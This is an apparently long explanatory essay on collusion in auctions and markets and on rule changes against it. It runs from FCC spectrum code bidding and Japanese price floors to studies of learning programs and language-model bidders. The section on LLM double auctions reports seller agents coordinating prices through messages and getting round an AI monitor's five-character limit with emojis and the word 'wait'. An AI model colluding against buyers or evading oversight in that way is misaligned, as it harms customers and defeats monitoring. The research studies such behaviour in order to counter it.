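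In its October 1997 notice *Mercury PCS II, LLC*, the FCC declared the company "apparently liable" for $650,000. According to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*, this was $50,000 for each improper signal, which makes 13 signals. The notice only proposed the sum, and Mercury planned to contest it, though later accounts often call it a fine.

The Justice Department sued Mercury in November 1998 and settled on the same day. It brought parallel cases against two other bidders, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding. The settlement barred Mercury from identifying licences in its bids for ten years, but the department sought no damages because it did not think a trial was worth the cost and risk. High Plains was unhappy that the complaint treated it as a party to an illegal agreement. In its response to public comments, the department acknowledged that High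 Plains considered itself a victim of the scheme and had reported the codes itself. Mercury eventually got all 32 of its licences. High Plains appealed against the FCC's decision to award them, and Chief Judge Ginsburg wrote the court's opinion.

RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings* reports that, by the time of the settlements, the FCC had already changed its bidding software to rule out trailing numbers, which made such codes impossible. In later auctions, bidders chose from a short list of amounts instead of typing their own, a system known as click-box bidding.

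A bidder who cannot put a code in a bid can still bid on a rival's licence and hope that the rival understands why. Laboratory experiments suggest that two bidders may be able to collude using only ordinary bids. In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk had people bid for two items sold at the same time in ascending auctions. The participants could not talk to each other, and each knew only their own values for the items.

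In one of the paper's worked examples, the first bidder values A at 38 and B at 8, and the second values A at 36 and B at 29. If they compete, the first wins A at 36, the second wins B at 8, and the seller receives 44. To collude, each starts by bidding on the item it prefers, which for both is A. When the price of A reaches 8, the second bidder could raise it to 9 and hope for a profit of 27, but it earns 28 by taking B at the minimum price of 1. The first bidder then leaves B alone, because bidding on it would restart the competition for both items. The seller receives 9. The first bidder's profit rises from 2 to 30, and the second's from 21 to 28.

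Pairs of participants often colluded in this way, but groups of five did not. An earlier version of the work, *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities* (Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, 2001), found no evidence of collusion in the larger groups.

The FCC next planned to withhold bidders' identities in a large 2006 auction if competition looked weak, but there was enough competition for it to publish them. In its 2008 auction of the 700 MHz band, it withheld them until the bidding had ended. A bidder that doesn't know who outbid it in Lubbock cannot tell which licence to bid up in retaliation. Withholding identities doesn't help when a bidder has only one possible rival, because it can work out who placed the other bid.

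In *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2009), Patrick Bajari and Jungwon Yeo compared how often bidders made retaliatory bids and unusually large jumps in four auctions held under progressively tighter rules. The pattern suggested that the rule changes had limited tacit collusion. But the auctions sold different licences to different companies over more than a decade, and Bajari and Yeo describe their comparison as a simple exercise with a number of limitations. It cannot separate the effect of hiding bidders' names from that of restricting bids.

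### What disclosure does for honest bidders and for colluders

The FCC had good reasons for publishing so much. Mobile services of this kind were new in 1996, and bidders were unsure how much the services would cost to provide or how much customers would pay. A company could use the other companies' bids to check its own estimate and change its plans for combining neighbouring licences. Publishing bids also lets losing bidders and the public confirm that the auctioneer sold to the highest bidder. It can even expose collusion, as it did when High Plains saw Mercury's codes and could complain about them. The government then built its case on the record of the bids.

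The same information helps colluders detect and punish those who break the agreement. The FCC knew of this danger before the first sale and restricted what bidders could tell one another about their strategies, but it relied mainly on competition law to deter collusion.

Delay matters as well as secrecy. In the condition for lasting collusion, a cheat earns the high profit D for one round before the others respond. If they take T rounds to find out, the condition becomes

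δ^T ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

In the pricing game described earlier, the required discount factor rises from about 0.39 to 0.63 if sellers need two rounds to discover a price cut, and to 0.79 if they need four.

Denmark made the opposite change in 1993, when its competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. The authority hoped that better-informed buyers would make the market more competitive, but average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year of the first publication.

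In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (1997), Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. They concluded that publication had weakened price competition by letting the producers see one another's prices. The episode covers a single industry over a short period, but the size and timing of the rise make it a serious warning against publishing each seller's prices as a remedy for collusion.

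### Supply information in India's vegetable auctions

An auctioneer can also help colluders by publishing information about supply. India's electronic National Agriculture Market (eNAM) lets registered traders bid online for farm produce. *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency in Repetitive Simultaneous Ascending* (Das, Sarkar and Jadhav, 2026) studies two eNAM markets in West Bengal. Traders there see the size and quality of each lot and the amounts that arrived and sold over the past few days, but not the losing bids.

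Competition is weak, with the eight vegetables in the study averaging between 2.0 and 3.0 bids per lot. Das and colleagues argue that the same few traders, knowing roughly how much produce is coming, have little reason to compete for any one lot. They can take some lots and leave the others to their rivals.

The paper uses "code bidding" to mean bids that cluster around a recent average, which is less explicit than Mercury's numbers. In its example, one trader bids 100 on the first lot and 120 on the second. Another bids slightly over 110 on both, so each wins one lot. The traders exchange no messages, and either could have chosen those bids for innocent reasons.

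As evidence, Das and colleagues compare the average bid on each lot with the second-highest. They reason that if competition were strong, the second-highest bid should be above the average. For seven of the eight vegetables they found the reverse, on a statistical comparison that accounts for both the level and the spread of the bids. They attribute the one exception, pointed gourd, to its steady supply and varied quality.

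This test cannot distinguish collusion from a shortage of bidders. In one auction of bitter gourd, two traders bid 3,400 and 3,500 rupees per 100 kg, for an average of 3,450. When there are only two bids and they differ, the second-highest is the lower one, so the average is always above it, whether or not the traders are colluding. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could be mechanical when there are so few bids.

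Their second piece of evidence is that arrivals and sales did little to predict a day's most common price, which they take as a sign that traders held prices steady regardless of supply. But their calculation also included the day's lowest and highest prices, which together almost determine the most common one, so supply could add very little to the prediction. In separate regressions in the same paper, they found that prices fell when more produce was available.

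Sellers on eNAM can defend themselves only by rejecting the highest bid and offering the lot again later. This works like an unannounced reserve price, but sellers cannot wait long for a better bid because the vegetables have to be sold within about two days of reaching the market. The study shows that these markets have the conditions for tacit collusion. It cannot show that supply information causes collusion, because the platform did not change what it disclosed.

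### Why a minimum price can make contracts cheaper

Hiding bids makes it harder for a cartel to notice cheating, while a price floor leaves bids public but makes the cartel's punishment milder. In public works auctions, where the lowest bid wins, a city with a price floor rejects any bid below it. Chassang and Ortner (2019), in *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, explain how a floor can reduce what the city pays, even though it seems to favor the builders.

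Suppose two builders can each carry out a contract for 70, and the city will pay at most 100. They agree that one will win at 100 and that they will split the profit of 30 equally, perhaps through a subcontract, so each earns 15 per contract. A builder who cheats by bidding just under 100 earns almost 30 once. A price war then drives bids down to 70, and neither builder makes a profit. Collusion therefore requires a discount factor of at least (30 − 15) / (30 − 0), or 0.5.

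Now the city sets a floor of 80. In a price war both builders bid 80, and each wins half the time and earns an average of 5 per contract. The required discount factor rises to (30 − 15) / (30 − 5), or 0.6. Builders with a discount factor of 0.55 could collude before but no longer can, so the price falls from 100 to 80. The floor makes collusion harder because it raises N, the profit that a cheat can still expect after the cartel collapses.

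The floor in this example is also risky, because it would have raised the price from 70 to 80 if these builders had been competing all along.

In Chassang and Ortner's full model, builders' costs differ from one contract to the next. The members of the cartel know one another's costs and can pay one another. For each contract, they let the builder with the lowest cost win at some price b. Every other bidder whose cost is below b could undercut and earn the difference between b and its own cost. The cartel can hold the price at b only if

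the sum of these temptations ≤ δ × (value of future collusion − value of the worst punishment),

where both values are totals for all members. The right-hand side is what the members stand to lose if the agreement breaks down, and the cartel can divide it among them through payments.

Say three builders with costs of 70, 80 and 85 bid on a contract with a ceiling of 100. If the first wins at 100, the other two forgo profits of about 20 and 15 by not undercutting it. The cartel can sustain this price if the right-hand side of the condition is at least 35. Suppose a price floor makes punishment less severe and reduces the right-hand side to 25. The cartel can then survive only by lowering its price to 95 or less, since at 95 the forgone profits are 15 and 10.

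Without a price floor, cartel members can reduce a cheating member's future profit to zero by underbidding it whenever it bids. A floor above the lowest possible cost prevents this, because the cheating member can always bid the floor and will sometimes win at a profit. In the model, even a floor at the low end of the cartel's usual winning bids, where it hardly affects any contract directly, weakens the punishment enough to lower prices on other contracts.

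Setting a price floor is the opposite of the usual advice for procurement auctions, which is to lower the price ceiling against a bidding ring. The two measures address different problems, so a city could use both. McAfee and McMillan studied how a ring gets its members to reveal their costs honestly, while Chassang and Ortner studied how it gets them to keep to the agreement.

### Why the fall should appear above the floor

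A price floor raises bids that would otherwise have been below it, but it may also lower bids by weakening a cartel. Because these effects pull the average winning bid in opposite directions, Chassang and Ortner focus on contracts whose winning bid is above the floor, where the floor should lower bids only if bidders were colluding.

If builders compete and know one another's costs, the winning bid equals the second-lowest cost, or the floor if that is higher. A floor of 80 therefore does not change the price of a contract that would have sold for 90. If builders do not know one another's costs, some who would have bid slightly above 80 will bid exactly 80 to improve their chances, which raises the average of the bids that remain above the floor. Under competition, then, the average bid above the floor should stay the same or rise. A fall suggests a cartel that had been relying on the threat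 of a price war.

### Fourteen Japanese cities

Chassang and Ortner tested this on 10,533 public works auctions held between 2007 and 2016 in 14 cities in Ibaraki prefecture, north-east of Tokyo. All the cities used first-price auctions with a price ceiling based on engineers' cost estimates, and six introduced a price floor during the period. The six cities said they wanted to prevent bids so low that the builder would have to cut corners, and Chassang and Ortner found no sign that changes in bidding had prompted the decision.

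There was reason to suspect collusion. Winning bids were so close to the ceiling prices that the auctions saved the cities only 7.5% compared with paying the ceiling. Earlier research had also found widespread bid rigging in Japanese procurement.

The richest data come from Tsuchiura, a city of about 143,000 people that introduced a floor on 28 October 2009. Its floors ranged from 75% to 85% of the ceiling, with a median of 80%. Chassang and Ortner compared the change in its winning bids with the change over the same period in two nearby cities, Tsukuba and Ushiku, which had no floor at the time. They did the same for each of the other five cities, choosing comparison cities with a similar population and density. The results, in percentage points of the ceiling price, were:

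| | Winning bids above 80% of the ceiling | All winning bids |
|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiura | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| All six cities | −2.1 | −1.5 |

The evidence that floors weakened collusion is stronger than the evidence that they saved the cities money, because both figures in the first column are statistically significant and neither figure in the second is.

The fall in Tsuchiura's winning bids was also uneven. Among those above 80% of the ceiling, the 25th percentile fell from an estimated 93.5% of the ceiling without the floor to 88.1% with it. The median barely moved, from an estimated 95.6% to 95.9%, and the highest bids did not fall, so builders still charged nearly the maximum on many contracts.

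Chassang and Ortner also tested whether the floor may have attracted attention and brought in new competitors. They separated regular bidders, who might belong to a cartel, from occasional bidders, whom they treated as outsiders. In their model, a cartel facing an outsider bids low enough that the outsider can win only by bidding its own cost or the floor. Outsiders' winning bids above the floor should therefore stay the same when the cartel weakens. If extra competition were responsible, everyone's bids should fall.

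The results are consistent with a weakened cartel. Before the change, Tsuchiura's regular bidders won at higher prices than occasional bidders. Afterwards, regular bidders' winning bids above the 80% line fell by 2.1 to 2.9 points more than occasional bidders' did, depending on how the economists defined a regular bidder. Across all six cities, the difference was 1.6 points. The change in occasional bidders' prices was not statistically significant.

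The 80% cut-off could bias the results. If a floor of 82% lifts a bid from 75%, that bid joins the group above the cut-off near the bottom and lowers the group's average, even in a competitive market. However, the results were the same with cut-offs of 78% and 82%. Comparing regular and occasional bidders across all contracts avoids this problem, and the difference between them remains. On that measure, occasional bidders in Tsuchiura won at prices 2.4 to 4.7 points higher after the change, while regular bidders' prices fell slightly or stayed about the same. The city paid more to the occasional bidders who had been offering it the lowest prices, which cancelled much of what it gained from the regular bidders.

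### Large cartels and the level of the floor

Chassang and Ortner show that a large cartel can survive by telling most of its members to stay away from each auction. Tsuchiura had 82 regular bidders, but an average of only 3.8 companies bid on each contract. Each additional bidder adds another temptation to the left-hand side of the condition, so a cartel is easier to sustain when fewer members take part. If a member turns up uninvited, the others can see it and underbid it immediately, so it gains nothing. A price floor limits this punishment too, because the others can't bid below it. After Tsuchiura introduced a floor, more companies took part in its auctions, including likely cartel members.

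A city's gain depends on where it sets the floor. When the economists fitted their model to Tsuchiura's data, the estimated effect on the average winning bid ranged from an 11% fall to an 11% rise. Low floors reduced the average and high ones increased it. They advise setting the floor at the lowest winning bid seen so far. This floor changes nothing if the builders are competing and can only lower prices if they are colluding, so the city does not need to know which is true. It does need to revise the floor as costs change, and to lower it if many bids start to land exactly on it.

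The floor must also be one that bidders cannot influence. Some Italian procurement auctions calculate the minimum from the submitted bids. Chassang and Ortner expect this to work less well against collusion, because a cartel that wants to punish a cheating member can lower the floor by submitting a set of low bids.

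## AI bidders under different auction rules

Hidden bids and price floors work against colluding bidders who watch one another and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Software now does much of the bidding in online advertising, and some of it can do neither. In 2019 Google switched Ad Manager, its system for selling display ads, from second-price to first-price auctions. It also began telling bidders, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated both changes with simple learning programs and found that each had a large effect on the seller's revenue.

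### Two Q-learning bidders

Two programs compete in one auction after another for an item that is always worth 1 to each of them. They can bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, and a tie gives each an even chance of winning. Like Calvano and colleagues' sellers, the programs use Q-learning with occasional random trials, but each keeps only a list of 19 estimates, one for the long-run profit from each possible bid. After each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it has just made:

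new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (profit just earned + 0.99 × highest estimate on the list).

The 0.05 is the learning rate, which sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and the 0.99 is the discount factor. Each program receives only whether it won and what it earned. The programs keep no record of earlier bids, so they cannot follow a rule such as "bid high if the other bidder did so last time" and cannot deliberately punish each other.

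Competitive bidders would bid 0.95 in either a first-price or a second-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. In second-price auctions, the programs settled on bids of 0.95, and the seller's average revenue was also 0.95. In first-price auctions, average revenue was 0.24. The programs still settled on equal bids, but at many different levels, most of them low.

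The programs might have become stuck at low bids because their random trials died out over time. To check, the economists let a pair of programs experiment at a constant rate for 100 million auctions. The second-price bidders still bid 0.95 most of the time, while the first-price bidders moved among several low bids.

### Why first-price bids stay low

Suppose both programs bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. Then one tries bidding 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other earns nothing, so it tries different bids until it also bids 0.35, and each then earns 0.325 on average. But both still hold an estimate of what bidding 0.30 earns from when they were earning 0.35 with that bid. Bidding 0.30 starts to look better again, and both may return to it by chance.

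In a second-price auction, the program that outbids its rival's 0.30 pays 0.30 however high it bids. It earns 0.70 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no incentive to keep its bid close to 0.30. The rival has to match the higher bid, and over time both bids rise to 0.95.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others:

- A second-price auction has a bid that is best whatever the rival does, which may be easier to learn. But when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, no such bid existed, and the programs still competed if the mixture was close to the second-price rule.
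- At low bids, fewer of the possible higher bids pay off immediately in a first-price auction, so random trials may miss them. Restricting the programs to trying neighbouring bids removed most of this difference and barely changed the results.
- Second-price bidders may simply never discover that low bids are profitable. When the economists started both programs at 0.40 and gave them enough room to experiment, the second-price pair returned to competition anyway.

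The economists then biased the programs' experimentation towards low bids. Bids fell below the competitive level in both formats, as their explanation predicts.

The usual market-side fixes helped the seller less than the choice of auction format. A reserve price of 0.20 removed the outcomes below it but left the rest of the pattern largely unchanged. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99, but low bids returned at 0.999.

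### Telling bidders what would have won

The cycle in first-price auctions depends on an out-of-date estimate, because a program that bids 0.35 doesn't update its estimate of what 0.30 would earn. If the auctioneer reveals the rival's bid, the program can calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all 19 estimates at once. Against a rival bidding 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, so the estimate for 0.30 falls and the program no longer has a reason to return to it. In 500 simulations with this information, first-price bids rose to around 0.90, close to the competitive level.

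This is the opposite of what happened in the spectrum auctions, where publishing bids helped Mercury threaten High Plains. The programs here have no memory of recent bids, so they can't use the information to retaliate, only to improve their estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders might respond to the disclosure by switching to programs that do remember recent bids, in which case it could backfire.

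Even with Q-learning bidders, more information can reduce the seller's revenue. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues simulated the auctions that search engines use to sell ads, in which several slots are for sale and the price of each depends on the next bid down. Revenue was substantially higher when the programs had less detailed information about rivals' bids. The two results don't contradict each other, because this simulation used a different auction rule and bidders that differed from one another. But an auctioneer cannot assume that Google's form of disclosure will raise revenue elsewhere.

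### Low bids without threats

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain this kind of cycle mathematically and call it spontaneous coupling. They study a class of learning programs that includes basic Q-learning, beginning with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing but both do better if neither competes. The programs experiment independently, but their errors become linked because each one's profit depends on what both do. When one starts competing, the other soon follows, and both learn that competing earns little. Neither has tried cooperating recently, so each one's estimate of the profit from cooperating still reflects the period when both cooperated, and both gradually return to cooperating.

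The cause is that a program updates its estimate of an action it uses often much faster than its estimate of one it rarely uses. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that programs that update all their estimates at the same speed avoid the trap and learn never to play an action that is always worse than another. An owner or regulator could therefore make an agent-side fix by changing the learning rule. An auctioneer can get the same effect from the market side by giving the programs enough feedback, and Banchio and Mantegazza work out the minimum needed. Without such a fix, coupling can also divide a market. In their model of search advertising, the programs learn to win different keywords instead of competing for all of them.

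Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, trace a similar outcome to how programs explore. They study bandit algorithms, which learn the average reward from each action and balance trying new actions against using the best one found so far. The programs in their study have no information that a rival exists.

Suppose two sellers each earn 0.6 if both charge a high price and 0.3 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. If the sellers are identical programs with no randomness and the same starting estimates, they choose the same price in every round. Each therefore records earnings of 0.6 at the high price and 0.3 at the low price, and settles on the high price. Neither learns that undercutting would earn 1, because whenever one cuts its price, the other does too.

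Douglas and colleagues prove that collusive outcomes always emerge when both programs use such deterministic rules. They sometimes emerge when random exploration fades over time, and never in the long run when both programs keep exploring at random. A small amount of randomness, such as in how a program breaks ties, may not prevent them.

Requiring permanent random exploration would be a simple agent-side fix, but a firm would not choose it voluntarily, because it loses money when its program keeps trying actions that past results suggest are worse. The guarantee also doesn't extend to every kind of learner. Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price bidders kept experimenting for 100 million auctions and still bid low. One likely reason is that they use Q-learning, which gives old results less and less weight, while the bandits covered by the guarantee average all their past earnings from an action.

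As in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, remedies that weaken retaliation, such as price floors and hidden names, do not work in these markets because the programs never retaliate. Douglas and colleagues point out that banning programs from reacting to rivals' prices would fail for the same reason.

A regulator would need to know why prices are high, and it cannot learn this from prices alone. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) compares learned bidding in several simulated power markets with similarly high prices. In two low-demand cases, tests of the agents' behaviour pointed to tacit collusion, though bids stayed above the competitive level even after the researchers made the agents short-sighted. In a medium-demand case, the agents did not punish one another, and market power created by the electricity grid was the more plausible cause of the high prices.

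### Language models as bidders

Language models can remember earlier auctions and reason about a rival, so the feedback that stopped Q-learning bidders from colluding may affect them differently. Fish and colleagues gave that feedback to GPT-4 bidders in their first-price auction experiment. After winning, an agent was told what bid would have been enough to win, and after losing, it was told the winning bid. It could see this information for the last 100 auctions.

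When reminded that low bids mean low payments, the two agents still kept 11.5% of the item's value each, leaving the seller with 77%. When they were reminded instead that high bids win more often, the seller received almost 99%. The difference was statistically significant, although there were only 12 runs of 300 auctions for each wording. Feedback on the winning bid therefore did not guarantee competition between language models, whose bids depended heavily on a few words in the prompt.

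In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety (2025) tested several language models in repeated Dutch auctions without letting them communicate. In a Dutch auction held to buy a service, the posted payout rises until a bidder accepts it. Bidders can earn more if they all wait, but any one of them can take the job by accepting slightly earlier.

Bidders have an incentive to wait for the highest payout only if they value future auctions enough. If n identical bidders all wait, have an equal chance of getting the job and compete in every later auction once somebody accepts early, collusion lasts only if their discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, as in Ivaldi and colleagues' model of sellers with identical products. That minimum is 0.50 with two bidders, 0.67 with three, 0.80 with five and 0.90 with ten. Tolety derives a threshold for sustainable collusion from a minimal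 model of the auction, and the simulations matched the model's prediction. Payouts were above the competitive level in small auctions and returned to it as the number of bidders increased.

Some models coordinated by accepting at an obvious moment that the other bidders were likely to pick too, while others followed patient strategies that tracked the incentives in the auction model. Tolety concludes that changing the market structure can be more effective than limiting the models' capabilities. This favours changing the market rules, at least where a platform can attract more bidders who decide independently.

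Bidders that run on the same model may not be independent in this sense. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) finds that their bids can move together and lower the seller's revenue even when the bidders don't communicate.

### Messages, oversight and a demanding boss

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let agents talk in a double auction, where buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Five buyers and five sellers, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, traded a metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round, at a price halfway between the matched bid and ask.

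The researchers compared sessions with and without messaging between sellers. They then added two kinds of pressure, oversight and urgency, to the sessions with messaging. Under oversight, they warned sellers in the prompt that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded, and another AI agent scored the sellers' messages. If it found serious collusion, it limited all later messages to five characters. Under urgency, each seller received a note in which the chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of its trades and would decommission it if margins were poor.

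| Condition | Average trade price | Total seller profit | Lots sold, out of 150 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing total profit by the average margin over the $80 cost. It suggests that higher prices did not make the sellers richer because many lots went unsold. The sellers had encouraged one another to wait, with one writing, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". By the same rough calculation, the messages cut the buyers' total gain from about $980 to $410.

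With ten sessions in each of the two messaging conditions, the confidence intervals overlap for both price and profit. The evidence that sellers tried to coordinate is stronger. With messages, their asks were higher and grew more alike over time, and an AI judge that did not see the messages found more signs of coordination in their private reasoning. A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, likewise reports that language models formed cartels once they had a message channel, in auctions with three buyers and three sellers.

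Agrawal and colleagues treat any price over $90 as above the competitive level, because $90 is halfway between cost and value. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, every lot could sell at any price from $80 to $100. A price of $92 could reflect hard bargaining rather than collusion, so comparing prices between conditions is more informative than measuring their distance from $90.

Oversight lowered the average price by about $4, and here the confidence intervals do not overlap. Some sellers tried to get round the five-character limit with emojis, a downward arrow or the word "wait". The experiment applied the warning, the monitoring and the limit together, so it cannot show which caused most of the drop.

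Adding urgency eliminated the effect of oversight, and prices were about $96 whether or not anyone was watching. Much of this may not be collusion, because the chief executive's note rewarded a high price per trade instead of total profit, which gave each seller a reason to refuse low bids whatever the others did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. For a regulator, this means monitoring agents' messages can fail when an owner's instructions already push every agent towards high prices.

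### Does a second-price auction help or hurt?

Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations support using second-price auctions, while the research on bidding rings supports using first-price auctions because ring members have more to gain in them from cheating on each other. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different bidders.

An appendix to Banchio and Skrzypacz works out what patient, fully rational bidders could do in the same auction. Suppose two bidders take turns winning at a price close to zero, and return to competition for ever if the wrong one wins. In a first-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is to lose could bid slightly more than its rival and earn almost 1 immediately. If it waits, it earns 1 in the next auction and in every second auction after that, which is worth

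δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + … = δ / (1 − δ²).

Waiting is better if the discount factor δ is at least 0.62. In a second-price auction, the chosen winner can deter cheating by bidding almost 1, as the winner in a bidding ring does, so the required δ falls to about zero.

The simulated programs couldn't take turns this way because they did not record who had won the previous auction. One program also couldn't win every time, because the permanent loser would earn nothing, try other bids and learn that matching its rival's bid of 0.95 earns a little. The second-price format therefore protected the seller from programs too simple to take turns.

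| Threat to the seller | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs without memory | Average revenue of 0.24, or about 0.90 with feedback on the winning bid | Average revenue of 0.95 |
| Patient bidders who take turns | Needs a discount factor of 0.62 | Works at almost any discount factor |
| A ring that agrees on a winner for a single sale | Other members gain by outbidding the winner | Other members gain nothing by outbidding the winner |

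A seller facing memoryless bidding programs can use a second-price auction, or a first-price auction with feedback. If the bidders might form a ring and agree on who will win, the first-price format is safer. Feedback adds little to the risk of a ring if it reveals only the lowest bid that would have won, because a chosen winner that loses the auction already knows that another bidder outbid it.

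Language models fit neither description neatly. Like ring members, they can remember who won and can make agreements if they have a way to communicate. Yet Fish and colleagues' agents kept their bids down in a first-price auction without communicating. In all three experiments with language models described above, the winner's own bid or ask affected the price, so these experiments cannot show whether a second-price rule would make such agents compete or help them take turns.

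Simple programs also differ in how they respond to the auction format. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied the auction rules and the programs' settings together across several kinds of bidder. With Q-learning and fixed values, the format made almost no difference on average, so the large gap Banchio and Skrzypacz found between formats depends on their particular settings. Second-price auctions raised more money from bandit algorithms, while first-price auctions raised more from budget-pacing programs, which major advertising platforms use to spread a fixed budget over many auctions.

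A pacing program lowers its bids when it is spending too fast, which can look like collusion in sales data. A seller who mistook this for collusion and switched to second-price auctions would lose revenue. Public procurement is another exception. *Algorithmic collusion and the minimum price Markov game* finds that awarding contracts to the lowest bidder is generally resilient to unplanned coordination among learning agents.

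The number of bidders affected revenue more consistently than the auction format did. In Rawat's simulations, having more bidders raised revenue for every kind of program, with effects ranging from about 11% of average revenue for Q-learning with fixed values to 29% for one of the bandit algorithms. Only budget size had a larger effect, and only for pacing programs. A seller can therefore benefit from attracting more bidders without knowing what software they use, unless the new bidders join a bidding ring.

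## Platform rules and penalties for AI sellers

An online marketplace decides which seller's offer shoppers see first, so it can reward a seller for cutting its price while others keep theirs high. A regulator usually can't do that, but it can fine sellers whose prices stay high. Researchers have tested both approaches on learning programs and on language models, with mixed results.

### Rewarding a price cut

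*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies a platform that gives the cheapest seller a prominent position. The seller keeps it until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. The margin makes it expensive to retaliate against a price cut, because a rival that only matches the new price doesn't regain the position. In the paper's main simulations, the prominent seller gets 70% of the market.

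In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022) trained a program to set a platform's rules for which sellers appear in the "buy box", the panel through which most shoppers place an order. Q-learning sellers adapted to the program's decisions as it learned. The program found rules that reduced collusion.

Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, points out two problems with prominence. A seller may not have the capacity to serve 70% of the market. And if costs differ, the lowest-cost seller may hold the prominent position because it is always cheaper, even when nobody is colluding. Banerjee instead proposes an order book that reserves some customers for a seller that makes a deep price cut.

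### How an order book protects a price cutter

The operator, which could be the platform or an independent company, asks buyers to commit some of their future purchases to any seller whose price is well below the recent average. It pools these commitments into an order book and offers it to the sellers. The seller with the lowest qualifying price gets the committed customers at that price for a fixed period. All other purchases stay in the open market.

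The Japanese price floors that Chassang and Ortner studied weakened punishment by limiting how far rivals could cut prices. An order book lets rivals cut as far as they like, but they can't win back the committed customers until the contract ends.

The effect can be large. In the pricing game described earlier, suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and earn 33.75 per round. One cuts its price to 1.66 and takes a book covering half of the market for five rounds, including the round of the cut. The other responds with a permanent return to competition. The price cutter then earns:

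| | Without the book | With the book |
|---|---|---|
| Round of the price cut | 41.17 | 53.6 |
| Each of the next four rounds | 22.30 | 44.2 |
| Each later round | 22.30 | 22.30 |

With the book, the price cutter earns more in each of the first five rounds than it did by colluding. The discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.39 to about 0.88. If the price war lasts only five to seven rounds, as it did among Calvano and colleagues' programs, cutting the price earns more than colluding no matter how patient the sellers are.

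The protection is this strong because the book covers half of the market, or 50 customers, whereas a colluding seller serves only 36.5. If the book covered less than about 26% of the market, the price cutter would earn less during the price war than it did by colluding.

Buyers also have to be willing to commit. Banerjee shows that a buyer gains from committing only if the contract price is below the average price it expects to pay otherwise, so an operator can't lure buyers into a bad contract when the market is already competitive. But in the example above, committed buyers pay 1.66 while the price war brings the open-market price down to 1.473, so a buyer that foresees the price war would prefer to let others commit. Banerjee's simulations avoid this problem by assuming that enough buyers always commit.

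### The order book with deep-learning sellers

Banerjee tested the order book on sellers that use deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-run value of each possible move with a neural network instead of a table. Each seller observes its own and its rival's price level, whether the rival has recently raised or cut its price, and how long that movement has lasted, but never the order book. It then sets its price relative to its rival's, choosing among six options from four steps below to three steps above, where a step is about 0.08.

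Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward–Punishment Schemes*, found that the standard Q-learning sellers punish price rises as well as price cuts, though punishing rises makes little sense as a way to protect high prices. Banerjee therefore checked how the new sellers responded to both. After one seller's price had stayed two steps lower for five rounds, the other seller's price had fallen by 0.057. After a rise of the same size, it had risen by 0.099. These sellers punished cuts and followed rises, as the theory of collusion predicts.

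Banerjee trained 100 pairs of sellers without the order book and 100 with it, for a million rounds each. The book covered half of the market for five rounds and required a price at least three steps below the average of the previous ten rounds. The average price was 1.646 without the book and 1.565 with it. This fall of 0.081 (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.101) closed 47% of the gap to the competitive price of 1.473. When one seller's costs were 20% higher than the other's, the average price fell from 1.692 without the book to 1.647 with it, closing 36% of a smaller gap.

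Sellers took up the book in only 10 of the 100 final test runs, so discounts to committed buyers explain little of the fall. The sellers had learned to price differently during training, when undercutting was less risky.

To find out why, Banerjee started trained pairs at the same high prices, forced one seller to cut its price by three steps, and then let both choose freely. The table gives the average change in the price cutter's profit across 800 such tests, on the same scale as the profits above.

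| Change in the price cutter's profit | Trained without the book | Trained with the book |
|---|---|---|
| In the round of the cut | +4.2 | +15.3 |
| In later rounds | −28.8 | +41.4 |
| In total | −24.6 | +56.7 |

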